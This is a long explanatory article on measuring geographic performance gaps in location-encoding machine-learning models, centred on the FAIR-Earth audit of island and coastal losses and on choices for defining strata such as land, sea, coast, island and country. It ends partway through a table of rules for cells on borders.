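# Measuring geographic bias in machine-learning models trained on global data

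## How models predict from coordinates, and what a geographic performance gap is

A geographic performance gap is a difference in a machine-learning model's error between groups of places, beyond what chance explains. For example, a model that predicted temperature to within one degree across France but only to within four degrees across Chad would have such a gap, provided the difference held up on new test points. These models make estimates for any point on Earth, such as whether it is land or sea, how warm the air is, which species live there, or how wealthy the neighbourhood is. Developers usually judge them by their average error over the globe. A geographic audit instead measures the error separately for each group of places, such as all islands or one country. Each group is called a stratum (plural strata).

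### From a coordinate to a prediction

The simplest of these models take in nothing but a latitude and a longitude. Most share a two-part form, which Rao, Crasto and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, High-resolution Geographic Representations with Slepian Functions*, write as

f(x) = NN(Φ(x))

Here x is a point on the globe. Φ is the location encoding, a fixed formula that turns latitude and longitude into many numbers. NN is a neural network, a chain of simple calculations with adjustable weights, and f(x) is the output.

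Suva, the capital of Fiji, is at about 18.1° south and 178.4° east. One common encoding replaces each angle with its cosine and sine, which gives −1.00 and 0.03 for the longitude and 0.95 and −0.31 for the latitude. A neural network multiplies these four numbers by its weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a nonlinear function, and repeats this over several layers. In a land-or-sea model, the last layer outputs the probability that Suva is on land, a number between 0 and 1. A temperature model outputs a number of degrees, and a species model outputs a probability for each species. During training, a program compares the outputs with known answers at thousands of points and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

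The trained network is a kind of map from which a user can request a value at any coordinate. It computes each value from its weights instead of looking it up in a table. Researchers call this an implicit neural representation, meaning a neural network that stores a map as a function from coordinates to values. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) explains that the level of detail the network can store depends partly on the settings of the encoding.

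### The main encodings

The simplest option is to give the network raw coordinates, but longitude jumps from 180 to −180 at the 180° meridian. In Fiji, which the meridian crosses, two points about 20 km apart can have longitudes of 179.9 and −179.9, so the network receives values from opposite ends of the scale. *Earth Embeddings* (Stewart, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that raw coordinates also gave overly smooth results and a bias by latitude.

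Encoding longitude with sines and cosines removes the break at the 180° meridian, because −180° and 180° then produce the same numbers. *A Review of Location Encoding for GeoAI* (2021) warns that the same method causes problems for latitude. In the version it describes, the formula also maps latitude onto a full circle, so the North and South Poles get identical encodings. Sine and cosine grids extend the method by using several wavelengths at once, with long ones for continents and short ones for local detail.

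These grids still treat the globe as a rectangle, which fits badly at the poles, where all meridians meet. Rußwurm, Klemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Geographic Location Encoding with Spherical Harmonics and Sinusoidal Representation Networks*, tested this with an artificial checkerboard that covered the sphere, scoring accuracy in 20° bands of latitude. The grid encodings lost accuracy near both poles. So a formula that the developer picks before training can by itself create an accuracy gap between places.

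Their alternative was spherical harmonics, wave patterns that cover the whole sphere and have no edges. The pattern of degree 0 is constant. Those of degree 1 are positive on one half of the globe and negative on the other, and each higher degree brings more and smaller bumps. A weighted sum of such patterns can reproduce a map:

f(λ, φ) = Σ_l Σ_m w_l^m · Y_l^m(λ, φ)

In this formula, λ is longitude, φ is latitude, Y_l^m is the pattern of degree l and order m (with m running from −l to l), and w_l^m is its weight. Nine weights are enough to give a crude outline of the continents. In practice, the developer cuts the sum off at some maximum degree L, and the encoding of a place is the list of the patterns' values there. *X Marks the Spot* (2026), which uses location encodings to work out where a photograph was taken, gets 100 numbers per place at L = 10, 400 at L = 20 and 1,600 at L = 40. (Rao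 and colleagues include one more degree, so they count (L + 1)² numbers.) According to Rao and colleagues, the finest detail is roughly 20,000/L km, or about 500 km at L = 40, which is one reason small islands cause problems.

Rußwurm and colleagues compared encodings by training models to classify locations as land or sea, using 5,000 random points for training and 5,000 evenly spaced points for testing. They paired each encoding with three networks: a single linear layer, a deeper conventional network, and a network built from sine functions.

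| Encoding | Linear layer | Deeper network | Sine network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 71.4% | 90.3% | 95.1% |
| One sine and cosine per angle | 74.4% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Sine and cosine grid | 81.7% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| Spherical harmonics | 94.4% | 95.9% | 95.8% |

The lowest figure should be read with a baseline in mind. Ocean covers about 71% of the planet, so a model could score 71% by outputting "sea" everywhere and getting every land point wrong. At the high end, the encodings perform almost equally when paired with a good network, at least in the global average.

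The pattern depends on the task. For eight climate variables, including temperature, the same team trained models on 1% of about 6.5 million grid observations. Mean squared error fell from 27.19 with raw coordinates and a linear layer to 0.58 with spherical harmonics and the deeper network. To identify species, they multiplied the location model's probabilities by those of a photo classifier that was 59.2% accurate on its own. With the sine network, this raised accuracy by 12.3 percentage points using spherical harmonics and 12.1 using raw coordinates.

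### What people use such models for

Rao and colleagues list air-quality forecasting, crop-yield estimation and species mapping among current uses. *Learning Administrative Boundary-Aware Location Encoders via Reverse Geocoding* (2026) adds urban planning, route navigation and local economic forecasting.

Many users no longer train the coordinate part of a model themselves. They download a pretrained location encoder, which turns any coordinate into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the place, and fit a small model of their own on top. Stewart and colleagues counted 14 location encoders by July 2026. A well-known one is SatCLIP, which Klemmer, Rolf and colleagues (2023) trained on 100,000 satellite images spread almost evenly over the world's land. One network encodes each image and another encodes its coordinates, and training adjusts both so that matching pairs get similar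 numbers and mismatched pairs get different ones. The user then needs only the coordinate network, which returns 256 numbers for any point. When predicting air temperature, models built on these numbers explained 91% of the variation at test points, against 82% for models built on raw coordinates, although the raw-coordinate result varied widely from run to run.

A shared encoder is convenient, but a weakness in it can pass into every model built on it. Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in an Earth Embedding?* that users lack principled tools for auditing what these embeddings contain.

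AI weather models instead take the state of the atmosphere as their main input and use patterns from decades of past weather to forecast its next state at every point of a grid (Lee, *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, 2026). The usual starting point is an estimate that combines a short-range forecast with readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft. *From observations to forecasts* (2026), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), presents a newer system that skips this estimate and starts directly from the observations. AI forecasts reach a very wide public. WeatherNext 3, for example, now feeds Search, Gemini and Maps, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). Despite the difference in design, an auditor can measure either kind of model's error at each place and group the errors by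 stratum.

### Two measures of error

When the answer is a category, such as land or sea, the usual measure is cross-entropy loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the right answer. Lower is better. Suppose two test points are both on land, and the model gives land a probability of 0.9 at one and 0.1 at the other:

−(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) / 2 = (0.11 + 2.30) / 2 ≈ 1.20

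Nearly all of the loss comes from the confident mistake. A model that gave land and sea equal odds everywhere would have a loss of 0.69, so a model with a higher loss in a stratum does worse there than if it had given equal odds.

When the answer is a quantity, such as temperature, a common measure is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Lower is again better. For errors of 1, 2 and 5 °C:

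√((1² + 2² + 5²) / 3) = √10 ≈ 3.2 °C

The plain average of those three errors is 2.7 °C. Squaring gives the large error extra weight, which is useful when one big error does more harm than several small ones.

### Three things called geographic bias

There is no universally accepted definition of geographic bias, as Wu, Cao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *TorchSpatial*, a software framework and benchmark for location encoders. Writers use the phrase for at least three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

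Coverage bias is uneven representation of places in a dataset. Several location encoders were trained on Flickr photographs, which Stewart and colleagues note are skewed toward tourist areas. Others were trained on volunteers' wildlife sightings from iNaturalist, which are skewed toward the United States and Europe. The encoder LIANet was trained only on satellite images of Germany. Coverage bias can distort a test as well as a model. Rußwurm and colleagues suspect that spherical harmonics helped so little on the species task because iNaturalist has few records at high latitudes, where a better treatment of the sphere would help most.

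A geographic performance gap is a difference in a model's errors between places. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, predicted household wealth from satellite images in ten countries. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering, to measure how well the predictions ranked places from poor to rich. The correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 over whole countries, from 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas alone, and from 0.40 to 0.82 among rural areas alone. Rural rankings were more accurate than urban ones in seven countries, and less accurate in Colombia, Peru and the United States. Much of the national accuracy seems to have come from distinguishing urban areas from rural ones, which is little help in finding the poor districts of a city.

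Uneven data coverage may explain a geographic performance gap, but gaps can also occur when coverage is even. In *No Location Left Behind*, Cai and Balestriero (2025) found high errors on islands even though their data came from a regular grid over the whole planet.

Output bias is a model's tendency to judge or portray some places less favourably than others, regardless of how accurate it is. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) had language models rate places on their residents' likability, morality, intelligence and work ethic. These ratings have no correct answers, so researchers need scores other than cross-entropy loss and RMSE. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked ten models 100 neutral forced-choice questions and scored how often they favoured a region without grounds. The scores ranged from 9.5 for GPT-3.5 to 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since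 superseded.

### What a gap can cost

Flood maps in Houston are a well-documented case. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maps the areas of the United States with at least a 1% chance of flooding in a year. These maps determine which owners must buy flood insurance, though they no longer set its price by zone alone, according to the American Flood Coalition's *Charting unknown waters*. Yilei Yu and colleagues compared the official zones in Harris County, which includes most of Houston, with an independent flood model. According to that model, 56% of flood-prone homes are outside the zones, as reported in Rice University's *As hurricane season peaks, Rice experts spotlight overlooked Houston flood risks*. About 603,000 people live in these homes. Compared with similar homes inside the zones, they are older and lower in quality, fewer are insured, and more are in Black and Hispanic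 neighbourhoods.

The comparison here is with another model, not a record of actual floods, so some of the disagreement may be that model's error. FEMA's maps come from engineering studies of rainfall, rivers and water flow, as a National Academies Press volume describes, although Cai and Balestriero cite them as a product of machine learning. Houston is still evidence of how a geographic gap can affect people, whatever method produced the map.

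Machine-learned maps can do the same kind of harm, since governments already use satellite-based poverty maps to direct social assistance in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Aiken and colleagues simulated aid programmes that targeted the poorest fifth of regions. When a map ranked rural areas as richer than they were, those areas received too little of the simulated aid.

### The steps of an audit

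The poverty-map study is also a short example of how to run an audit. It chose its two strata in advance, scored each one separately, repeated this over 100 random splits of the data, traced how the errors affected a decision, and then tried corrections. A fuller audit runs as follows.

1. State what the model predicts, who relies on it, and which error measure fits that use.
2. Divide the places into strata before looking at any errors.
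3. Choose test points, with enough in every stratum and at a known distance from the training data.
4. Score each stratum separately and calculate the gap.
5. Check that the gap exceeds chance, allowing for the tendency of nearby places to have similar errors.
6. Compare the model with a simple baseline in each stratum, to separate places that are harder to predict from places that the model serves badly.
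7. Search for clusters of error that the chosen strata miss.
8. Look for causes in the training data, the location encoding and the network.
9. Try a remedy, then score every stratum again in case the gap has moved elsewhere.

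## Why an average score can hide a failing place: islands and coastlines

When developers average a model's error over the globe, each group of places counts in proportion to its share of the test points. Islands have a very small share, so a model can do extremely badly on them and still get a good average score. Cai and Balestriero found this pattern in an audit presented at the ICLR 2025 conference. They used FAIR-Earth (Fairness Assessment for Implicit Representations of Earth Data), their dataset and audit method, to score coordinate models separately on land, sea, islands, coasts and individual countries.

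### The dataset

Cai and Balestriero put several existing maps onto one grid of 0.1° by 0.1° cells. The grid has 1,800 rows and 3,600 columns, or 6.48 million cells, which are about 11 km wide at the equator. They wanted to avoid the faults of some popular sources. For instance, a widely used elevation map from a Space Shuttle mission has gaps in steep or densely vegetated terrain, and a satellite record of night lights misses dim places, so rural areas can look less active than they are.

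| Map | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Land and sea | Share of water in each cell | NASA's IMERG rainfall dataset |
| Temperature | Air temperature by month | CHELSA climate dataset |
| Rain and snow | Total by month | CHELSA in the main text, MSWEP in the appendix |
| Carbon dioxide | Emissions by day | OCO-2 satellite in the main text, a gridded emissions dataset in the appendix |
| Population | People per unit of area | Gridded Population of the World, version 4 |

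The paper gives two sources for precipitation and for carbon dioxide, so anyone who reuses those two maps should check where the values came from. Each cell also has labels for the size of its landmass, its distance from the coast, its population density and its country. Users can change the thresholds that define an island or a coast. For their own analysis, Cai and Balestriero counted landmasses under 30,000 square miles (about 78,000 km²) as islands.

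The grid limits what an audit can find. Nauru, at 21 km², fills about a sixth of one cell, so a map with a single label per cell may count it as sea. Cells also shrink toward the poles. Half of them lie more than 45° from the equator, in regions that make up only 29% of the Earth's surface, so a plain average over cells gives those regions too much weight. Cai and Balestriero acknowledge that the grid may cause a polar bias and encourage users to bring in their own data where necessary.

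### The models and the task

Most of the audit used the land-or-sea task. In a 2024 workshop version of the paper, Cai and Balestriero explain that outside factors such as cloud cover often distort climate data, but the land-or-sea map is free of noise. Bad measurements therefore cannot explain a high loss on islands in this task.

They compared spherical harmonics with three older encodings. One, a hexagonal grid, uses sine and cosine waves in three directions 120° apart. The other two, SphereC+ and SphereM+, add products of latitude and longitude waves to an ordinary sine and cosine grid. They also tested their own encoding, spherical wavelets, made of patterns that each concentrate on a limited area.

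Researchers normally tune each model and report its best result. Cai and Balestriero instead trained models with every combination of a list of settings, because users often retune a model for their own purposes and so need to know how it behaves across settings. For spherical harmonics the list had:

- four training sizes, from 5,000 to 20,000 points;
- nine encoding sizes, from L = 5 to L = 25;
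- three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that keeps the resulting map smooth.

This makes 108 combinations for spherical harmonics, and the paper reports 984 configurations in all. An audit like this needs little computing power. The workshop version covered more than 150 model variations, and the full training run took about 48 hours on an eight-core machine without a graphics processor.

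With tuned settings and 5,000 training points, the overall cross-entropy loss was 0.146 for spherical harmonics, 0.159 for the hexagonal grid and 0.631 for both SphereC+ and SphereM+. With 20,000 points, the loss for the last two fell only to 0.626.

A model could get a loss of 0.63 while ignoring the coordinates completely. In a sample of 10,000 points that Cai and Balestriero describe, about 32% were on land. A model that output a land probability of 0.32 everywhere would have a loss of

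−(0.32 ln 0.32 + 0.68 ln 0.68) ≈ 0.63

The SphereC+ and SphereM+ models seem to have learned how much of Earth is land but nothing about where that land is. Rußwurm and colleagues reached 95.5% accuracy on a similar task with SphereC+ and a sine network. The failure is probably due to how the audit trained its models, so I would not count it against the encodings.

### Losses by group

For spherical harmonics, Cai and Balestriero report the following average losses across their cross-validation runs, with the figures as printed:

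| Training points | Overall | Land | Sea | Coast | Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 1.06 | 2.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| 15,000 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 2.85 |
| 20,000 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 2.66 |
| 25,000 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 2.61 |
| 30,000 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 2.51 |

Two of the sea entries look like mistakes. About two thirds of the points are at sea, so a sea loss of 0.80 at 30,000 points would push the overall loss above 0.5. The intended figure is probably 0.08. At 10,000 points, the overall loss of 0.13 is lower than both the land loss and the sea loss, which is impossible for an average of the two. Neither mistake affects the island and coast columns.

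The island loss of 2.74 is about four times the 0.693 that a model would get by giving land and sea equal odds. A model would get 2.74 if it confidently predicted sea at every island point, giving land a probability of e^(−2.74), or about 6.5%. A mixture could produce the same average, for example if the model mapped the larger islands correctly and gave land a probability below 1% on many of the smaller ones. The error maps in the workshop version fit a mixture of faults, since they show that the model missed some islands and blurred others together.

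The loss on coasts is also worse than a coin toss (0.693) at every training size, but it is much closer to that level than the loss on islands, and it falls steadily as training data increases. Six times as much training data cut the overall loss by 38% and the coast loss by 24%, but the island loss by only 8%.

One reason is that even 30,000 training points are sparse on a planet of 510 million km². If 5,000 points are spread evenly, there is one per 102,000 km². Viti Levu, the Fijian island where Suva is, covers about 10,400 km², so it would contain 0.1 points on average. With 30,000 points it would contain 0.6, and many smaller islands would still have none.

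The encoding's resolution is another obstacle. At L = 25, the largest size in the search, the finest detail in the spherical harmonics is about 800 km, while a round island at the 30,000-square-mile threshold would be about 315 km across. A neural network can resolve somewhat finer detail. Rußwurm and colleagues tested this on artificial checkerboards with smaller and smaller cells. With a single linear layer, accuracy began to drop when the cells were less than 18° apart for L = 10 and 9° for L = 20. With a sine network, both encodings stayed accurate down to about 6°, which is still roughly 670 km.

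### How the average absorbs the failure

If groups do not overlap and together cover all the test points, the overall loss is the sum of each group's share multiplied by its loss:

overall loss = Σ (share of group × loss of group)

To apply this to islands, an auditor needs their share of the points. In the sample of 10,000, Cai and Balestriero found 64 points on landmasses smaller than 40,000 square miles, roughly the size of Cuba's main island. This cutoff is higher than the 30,000 square miles that they used to define islands, so a share of 0.0064 is probably a little too high. At 5,000 training points, islands then contribute

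0.0064 × 2.74 ≈ 0.0175

to an overall loss of 0.16. About 0.6% of the points produce 11% of the loss, yet the total still looks good.

Now suppose a developer improved the model until it did no worse on islands than a coin toss. The islands' contribution to the overall loss would fall to 0.0064 × 0.693 ≈ 0.0044, lowering the overall loss by about 0.013, from 0.16 to 0.147. That improvement would be smaller than the reported spread of ±0.02. Even a perfect score on every island would lower the overall loss by only 0.0175. For the overall loss to rise by as much as its spread, the island loss would have to rise by 0.02 / 0.0064 ≈ 3.1, to about 5.9.

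At 30,000 training points, islands contribute 0.016 to an overall loss of 0.10. Their contribution has hardly changed while the loss from other places has fallen, so their share of the total has grown from 11% to 16%.

Separate scores for land and sea would still hide the high loss on islands. Small landmasses made up about 2% of the sample's 3,233 land points. If the land average includes them, they contribute about 0.054 of the 0.21 land loss, or about a quarter. A developer who saw only the 0.21 would have no reason to suspect this.

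Accuracy is even less sensitive, because it counts a confident mistake the same as a narrow one. A model that got every island point wrong would lose 0.64 percentage points of accuracy. The best spherical-harmonic models of Rußwurm and colleagues were wrong at about 4% of test points, so their errors could include every island point. Their labels also came from a low-resolution outline of the world's land, which probably omits many small islands, and missing those islands would not lower a model's score.

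The same arithmetic applies during training, where only about 32 of 5,000 points would be on small landmasses. Developers then usually choose the settings with the lowest average loss on a separate validation set. In this audit, a training set of 5,000 points came with a validation set of 1,000, of which about six would be on small landmasses. Training and the choice of settings therefore both favour whatever works on continents and open ocean.

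### Should groups improve together?

Cai and Balestriero expect losses to vary by place. A boundary between land and sea is harder to learn than the middle of an ocean, so islands and coasts will tend to have higher losses under any model. Cai and Balestriero therefore propose judging fairness by whether groups improve together. When a change of settings lowers the loss on land, it should also lower the loss on islands.

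To test this, they took the models with the same encoding and the same number of training points, and calculated the correlation between land loss and island loss. A correlation near 1 means that the settings that work well on land also work well on islands. A correlation near −1 means that whatever helps one tends to harm the other. Cai and Balestriero obtained these results:

| Training points | Spherical harmonics | Hexagonal grid |
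|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.73 | −0.53 |
| 10,000 | −0.88 | −0.62 |
| 15,000 | −0.88 | −0.10 |
| 20,000 | −0.68 | −0.28 |

The listed settings give 27 combinations per training size for spherical harmonics and 18 for the hexagonal grid. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.38 for spherical harmonics, or ±0.47 for the hexagonal grid, only one time in twenty. These limits are rough because runs that share settings are not fully independent. Still, all four correlations for spherical harmonics are well past the limit, while the last two for the hexagonal grid could easily be chance.

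In the workshop version, Cai and Balestriero test this more directly by picking the models with the lowest overall, island and coast losses and checking each one on the other groups. The best overall models did much worse on islands, and the best island models did even worse overall. Land and sea losses rose and fell almost together. Coast loss also moved in the same direction as overall loss, although coasts are as finely detailed as islands. Cai and Balestriero conclude that spherical harmonics can represent fine detail but have trouble when it is confined to a small area.

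Cai and Balestriero's explanation is that every spherical harmonic covers the whole globe. To raise the land probability at one island, the network has to combine many patterns that reinforce each other there and cancel out everywhere else. If the cancellation is imperfect, ripples appear in places that were smooth before, including the interiors of continents. Mathematicians call such ripples around a sharp jump the Gibbs phenomenon. A small or heavily smoothed model avoids the ripples but misses the islands. When Cai and Balestriero enlarged the encoding, the land loss levelled off and the island loss got worse.

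Rao and colleagues found the same effect with their own test, which they built because the FAIR-Earth package was, by their account, unreleased. They used detailed Natural Earth maps to make separate test sets for islands and coastlines. Raising the resolution of global spherical harmonics worsened performance on both. This is useful support because it comes from another team using different map data. *Tessellating The Earth* (2026) cites the FAIR-Earth result in a broader criticism of encodings that fix in advance how large an area each feature covers.

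However, this criterion is a correlation, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap between island loss and land loss. If every model's island loss were ten times its land loss, the correlation would be 1, while models with tiny gaps could have a negative correlation.

Cross-entropy can produce a negative correlation between loss on islands and loss elsewhere just because a model becomes more confident. Suppose a model misses an island and gives sea a probability of 0.90 both there and in the surrounding water. If new settings raise that probability to 0.95, the loss falls from 0.11 to 0.05 in the water and rises from 2.30 to 3.00 on the island, even though the island is missing from the map in both cases. Greater confidence would lower the loss on continents in the same way. An auditor could check for this by also counting the island points where the model gives sea a probability above 50%.

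### Differences between countries

Cai and Balestriero also scored countries that had more than 100 sampled points. The land-or-sea loss ranged from 0.001 in Honduras to 0.795 in Spain with spherical harmonics, and from 0.001 in Kyrgyzstan to 1.114 in Spain with the hexagonal grid. Both losses in Spain are worse than a coin toss would give.

The paper attributes the result to Spain's intricate Mediterranean coastline. Coasts probably do explain part of the range, since Kyrgyzstan has none and a model can score well there by predicting "land" everywhere. Honduras's score is harder to explain, because the country has a long Caribbean coast.

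Spain's high loss could also be partly due to an unlucky draw of training data. If 5,000 points were spread evenly, about five would fall in Spain, so a few badly placed ones could greatly affect the loss there. Cai and Balestriero generated the training data from the same random seeds for each model, so an unlucky draw near Spain would have affected both encodings. But their wavelet encoding did worst in Guyana, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Training on several new draws would show whether Spain's loss stays high.

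### Temperature changes the order

Islands are not always the worst group. For surface temperature, Cai and Balestriero report these mean squared errors, on a normalised scale instead of in degrees:

| Group | Spherical harmonics | Hexagonal grid |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 0.076 | 0.217 |
| Sea | 0.028 | 0.063 |
| Island | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| Coast | 0.083 | 0.249 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text misplaces the decimal point for land, sea and islands, giving the land error as 0.87 instead of the table's 0.087. It doesn't make this mistake for coasts, so they wrongly appear to have the lowest error. The text also discusses the misprinted figures as results for spherical harmonics, although they belong to the wavelet encoding.

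On the land-or-sea task, the island loss for spherical harmonics was 13 times the land loss. On the temperature task, the island error was about half the land error, and islands had the lowest error of any group with the hexagonal grid. This is probably because the surrounding sea keeps an island's air temperature close to its own. A model that blurs an island into the ocean gets the land-or-sea answer wrong there but may be only slightly off on temperature. Coasts had the highest temperature error with both encodings, since temperature can change abruptly where a continent meets the sea.

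The countries with the highest error also vary with the quantity being predicted. For temperature, error was highest in Panama with spherical harmonics and in Vietnam with the hexagonal grid. Both countries have long coastlines. Testing only temperature would have given an auditor little reason to worry about islands, so each group needs a separate score for every quantity a model predicts.

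## Dividing the globe into land, sea, coast, island and country

An auditor who wants to score islands separately first needs a rule for which grid cells count as islands. Every group needs a rule like this, and some of these rules change which places look badly served. Two audits applied their rules to cells of different sizes. Cai and Balestriero labelled the 0.1° cells of FAIR-Earth, while Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, labelled 1.5° cells, which are 15 times as wide. SAFE (Stratified Assessments of Forecasts over Earth) is their package for scoring weather forecasts by group.

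| Group | FAIR-Earth | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Land and sea | Share of water in the cell | Land if the cell touches any land |
| Islands | Landmasses under 30,000 square miles, adjustable | None |
| Coasts | Distance from the coast, adjustable | None |
| Countries | Natural Earth borders | geoBoundaries borders, 231 territories |
| Larger groups | None | 23 UN subregions, 4 World Bank income classes |

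### Land and sea

FAIR-Earth's land and sea labels come from a NASA file that gives the percentage of water in each cell, so an auditor has to pick a threshold. According to NASA's *IMERG Land-Sea Mask NetCDF*, people typically define sea as 100% water, or 75% to include waters near the coast. For land, they typically use 25% or 15% water. These strict thresholds suit a comparison of the open ocean with continental interiors. But they leave many coastal cells without a label, and FAIR-Earth's models had some of their highest losses on coasts.

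A single threshold of 50% water gives every cell a label, and *Land/sea mask*, a help page from the Dutch weather institute KNMI, recommends it for most purposes. SAFE treats a cell as land if it contains any land, which keeps small islands in the land group but also includes a lot of sea. Of the rules considered here, only SAFE's would count Nauru as land, because the island fills only a sixth of a 0.1° cell. A threshold of 50% or 75% water would make that cell sea, and the cell would have no label if sea meant 100% water and land meant at most 25% water.

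Choosing a threshold carefully doesn't correct errors in the map. According to NASA, the map file dates from the 1980s, when its makers used cells of a sixth of a degree, about 18.5 km at the equator, and converting it to 0.1° cells added no detail. NASA corrected errors in coastal regions in 2019, but considers the file due for an update and advises against using it for anything except certain rainfall products. Cai and Balestriero trained and tested their models on the same map, so its errors don't act like random noise in their results. However, a low loss on coasts shows only that a model reproduces this map, which may differ from the real coastline.

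Researchers also need to decide whether lakes count as land, because a file of water percentages doesn't distinguish a lake from the sea. NASA warns that too strict a definition of land excludes humid regions with many lakes and reservoirs. In SAFE, quirks in the border data make most lakes count as land, including Lake Baikal and five others of the world's 15 largest.

For a temperature model, both labels group lakes with places that behave differently. According to ECMWF slides, a lake can change the local air temperature by up to 10 °C in some weather, and by more than 1 °C in the long-run climate. Putting lakes in a separate group avoids the problem. Sützl, Choulga and colleagues, in *ECMWF's ancillary fields*, describe a similar approach in weather forecasting, where ECMWF divides each cell into shares of land, inland water and ocean. In an earlier version of SAFE, Masi and Balestriero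 also tried separate groups for land, ocean and lakes, labelling each cell by the point at its centre.

### Islands

Cai and Balestriero chose their limit of 30,000 square miles (about 77,700 km²) to include most of the "minor islands" of an earlier classification. Hispaniola, at about 76,000 km², therefore counts as an island, while Hokkaido, at about 78,000 km², does not. Hokkaido is so close to the limit that a different water threshold could change its classification.

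Raising the limit to 40,000 square miles would add Hokkaido, Ireland, Mindanao and Iceland. Lowering it to 25,000 would remove Banks Island in the Canadian Arctic, Sakhalin, Hispaniola and Sri Lanka. Hispaniola and Sri Lanka together have about 45 million people.

Such a change can affect the score even if the model stays the same. The four islands that would join at 40,000 square miles cover about 362,000 km², so about seven of 10,000 evenly spread points would fall on them. Cai and Balestriero's sample had 64 points below the higher limit, which leaves about 57 below the lower one. Suppose those 57 points have the published island loss of 2.74, and the seven on large islands have a loss of 0.2, similar to the loss on land:

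(57 × 2.74 + 7 × 0.2) / 64 ≈ 2.46

The definition alone would reduce the island loss by 10%. An auditor can guard against this by scoring several size classes. For example, Open Oceans' *Global Shoreline Dataset* divides the world's land into mainlands, big islands and small islands, using a shoreline map with 30-metre detail.

The world has more than 34,000 low-lying reef islands, with a combined area of nearly 11,000 km². They average about 0.3 km², or 0.3% of a 0.1° cell at the equator. Any grid that labels cells by majority will omit most of them, so an "island" score reflects very little of a model's performance on them.

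A coarse grid can also join an island to the mainland. The strait between Sweden and the Danish island of Zealand is about 4 km wide at its narrowest, less than the width of a cell. If a program labels the cells there as land and then treats touching land cells as one landmass, Zealand becomes part of the European mainland and is no longer counted as an island.

### Coasts

If an auditor defines the coast as every cell that contains both land and sea, its extent depends on the grid. Along a straight coast of 1,000 km near the equator, 0.1° cells give a coastal zone of about 11,000 km², while 1.5° cells give one of about 167,000 km². A model could have a high error in the first zone and a low error in the second, because most of the second is far from the shore.

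A distance band, such as all points within 50 km of the shore, depends less on the grid. The auditor should measure the distance in kilometres instead of counting cells, because cells narrow toward the poles.

The width of the coastal band depends on the question. When Rao and colleagues trained models to identify which of Japan's 47 prefectures a point was in, they tested only points within 2 km of a prefecture border, where the task is hardest. A similarly narrow band along the shore would show how sharply a model draws the coastline, but it would need a finer map than FAIR-Earth's, whose cells are 11 km wide at the equator. A wider band includes more test points and more of the places where coastal people live, but it gives errors at the shoreline less weight in the score. The land and sea sides should have separate scores, because a model can be good on one and bad on the other.

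Even when coast is defined by a fixed distance from shore, the area it covers depends on the detail of the shoreline map. A finer map follows more bays and headlands and includes more islets, so the measured coastline gets longer. Esri's *GIS for Science, Volume 3 Preview* puts the world's coastline at about 2.5 million km, more than 60 times the length of the equator. Islets have an especially large effect on the area classified as coast, since adding one remote islet to the map turns the sea within 50 km of it into coast, an area of π × 50² ≈ 7,900 km².

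### Countries, subregions and income classes

FAIR-Earth takes its borders from Natural Earth, a free collection of world maps, and SAFE takes them from geoBoundaries, an open research database. Natural Earth normally assigns disputed land to whoever controls it. The country files in geoBoundaries show each country's borders as that country represents them, so the files of two rivals can overlap. The choice of source can greatly affect a country's score. For example, including Western Sahara adds about 60% to Morocco's area, all of it desert.

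Auditors also have to decide whether to score dependent territories separately from the countries that govern them. Cai and Balestriero score Greenland separately from Denmark, which had the lowest temperature error of any country with their wavelet encoding. If they had combined the two, Greenland would have made up 98% of the area. SAFE likewise separates French Guiana from France, so errors over the Amazon rainforest don't affect the score for France, which is mostly temperate. A combined score might be more useful for questions about a government's responsibilities, but for most audits it would mix very different climates.

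Many territories are too small for a reliable score of their own. Grouping them by UN subregion gives larger units, which range from one territory in Antarctica to 25 in the Caribbean, but good performance in one territory can then hide poor performance in a neighbouring one.

SAFE's income groups follow the World Bank, which classifies economies by national income per person. Masi and Balestriero count 76 high-income territories, 57 upper-middle, 45 lower-middle and 34 low. These add up to 212, but the paper gives a total of 213. Another 18 territories have no class, and 15 of them are islands or island groups. These islands include Guadeloupe, Martinique, Réunion and Mayotte, which are legally part of France, a high-income country. An audit by income therefore leaves out some of the places most likely to have high errors, unless the auditor assigns them a class by hand.

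A national class also treats everyone in a country as equally rich. *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?* (Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti, 2025) instead uses an estimate of economic output per person for each grid cell. This can separate a poor region from a rich one in the same country, although researchers derived the estimates from coarser data. Population density is another way to divide a country, and it requires its own choices of data and thresholds.

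### Cells that belong to several groups

A cell in Fiji can be an island, a coast and part of Melanesia at once. Such overlap is acceptable, but it makes a performance gap between groups harder to interpret. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues compared ECMWF's AI forecasts with its physics-based forecasts in four overlapping groups: land, terrain below 500 metres, areas with high output per person, and urban areas. The patterns for high-output and urban areas were weaker than those for land and low terrain, and seemed to follow performance over land in general. Someone who looked only at output per person could have mistaken an effect of land for an effect of wealth.

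Overlaps within one set of groups need an explicit rule, because a cell on a border contains parts of two or more countries. The main options are:

| Rule | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The country at the cell's centre | Simple, and each cell counts once | A country that contains no cell centre disappears |
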